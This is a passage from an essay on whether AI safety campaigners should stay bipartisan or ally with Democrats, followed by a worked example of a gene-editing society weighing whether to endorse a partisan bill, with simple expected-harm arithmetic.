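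Even a clear result would not settle what campaigners should do. The post describes Trump as perhaps the only person who could order a freeze on advanced AI, and he has two more years in office. A quick change of policy could be worth a lasting loss of Republican trust if the danger is that close, but the loss would do much more harm if AI needs rules that survive several presidents. The two sides agree more than the post's title suggests, since the post supports funding right-wing groups concerned about AI. They mainly disagree about whether to keep a distance from famous partisans.

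### Joining the left

One reader of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argued that AI safety should give up on bipartisanship and join the left, because the left already wants to restrict AI while the right wants to race against China. The reader also believes that distrust of the left led many safety researchers to work for AI companies, and that left-wing colleagues would have made them more suspicious of the profit motive.

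The essayist replied that much of the left thinks AI is a fraud that does not work, which is nearly the opposite of thinking it could end the world. The essayist also pointed out that Republicans hold the presidency until at least January 2029 and that several of them, including Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, take the danger seriously.

Democratic leaders do not yet look like reliable partners for such an alliance. When Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call to stop building machines that people cannot control, none embraced it and about half did not respond. Almost none criticised it either, so the party could still adopt it.

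The 2022 climate law shows that a committed party can achieve a lot alone, but that its opponents can soon undo much of it. An alliance with the left would be most useful to AI safety if Democrats won full control of the government and one law were enough. It would be a poor choice if the danger came before then, or if campaigners needed the Senate to approve a treaty.

### A technical society is asked to endorse a bill

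The same questions come up in other fields, and *How new issues become polarized* names biotechnology as one that could divide the parties next. Suppose some Democrats ask a society of gene-editing researchers to endorse a bill. The bill would require clinics to report the treatments' side effects to a public registry, and would pay for treatment for patients who can't afford it. No Republican has sponsored the bill.

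The society should start by separating what its members know from what they want. They can judge whether doctors are missing side effects that a registry would reveal. They may also favour public funding, but how much taxpayers should spend on these patients is a question of values, and geneticists have no special authority on it.

Next, the society should check the bill for features that have divided legislators over AI. A bill about patient safety is less likely to split the parties than one about unequal access to treatment. Republicans may accept reporting requirements but object to a new licensing agency. If the only other supporters are groups allied with Democrats, the society will look like one of them. And if the bill covers research on embryos, the debate could turn into one about abortion.

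Before announcing anything, the society should ask Republicans on the relevant committees whether they would sponsor the registry as a separate bill. It should also ask its own members whether they would endorse the same text from a Republican, because members who would not are judging the sponsors rather than the bill. Members who own shares in companies that would profit from the bill should say so.

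The society could then recommend a registry without endorsing the bill, and give both parties the same estimate of what the funding would cost and achieve. In experiments, scientists usually lost little or no trust by recommending a policy, while *Nature* lost a lot by endorsing a candidate. The loss of trust from endorsing one party's bill is probably somewhere in between.

In some cases, the society should endorse the bill anyway. Suppose the registry would prevent 40 serious injuries a year, and the endorsement would raise the bill's chance of passing by 2 percentage points. The endorsement would then prevent 0.8 injuries a year on average (40 × 0.02). Suppose also that the society's safety guidelines prevent 100 injuries a year, and that the endorsement would make them 2% less effective because some doctors would stop trusting them. That would cause 2 extra injuries a year, so the society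 should not endorse the bill. But if the vote were close and the endorsement raised the chance of passing by 10 points, it would prevent 4 injuries a year on average and still cause only 2, so the society should endorse the bill.
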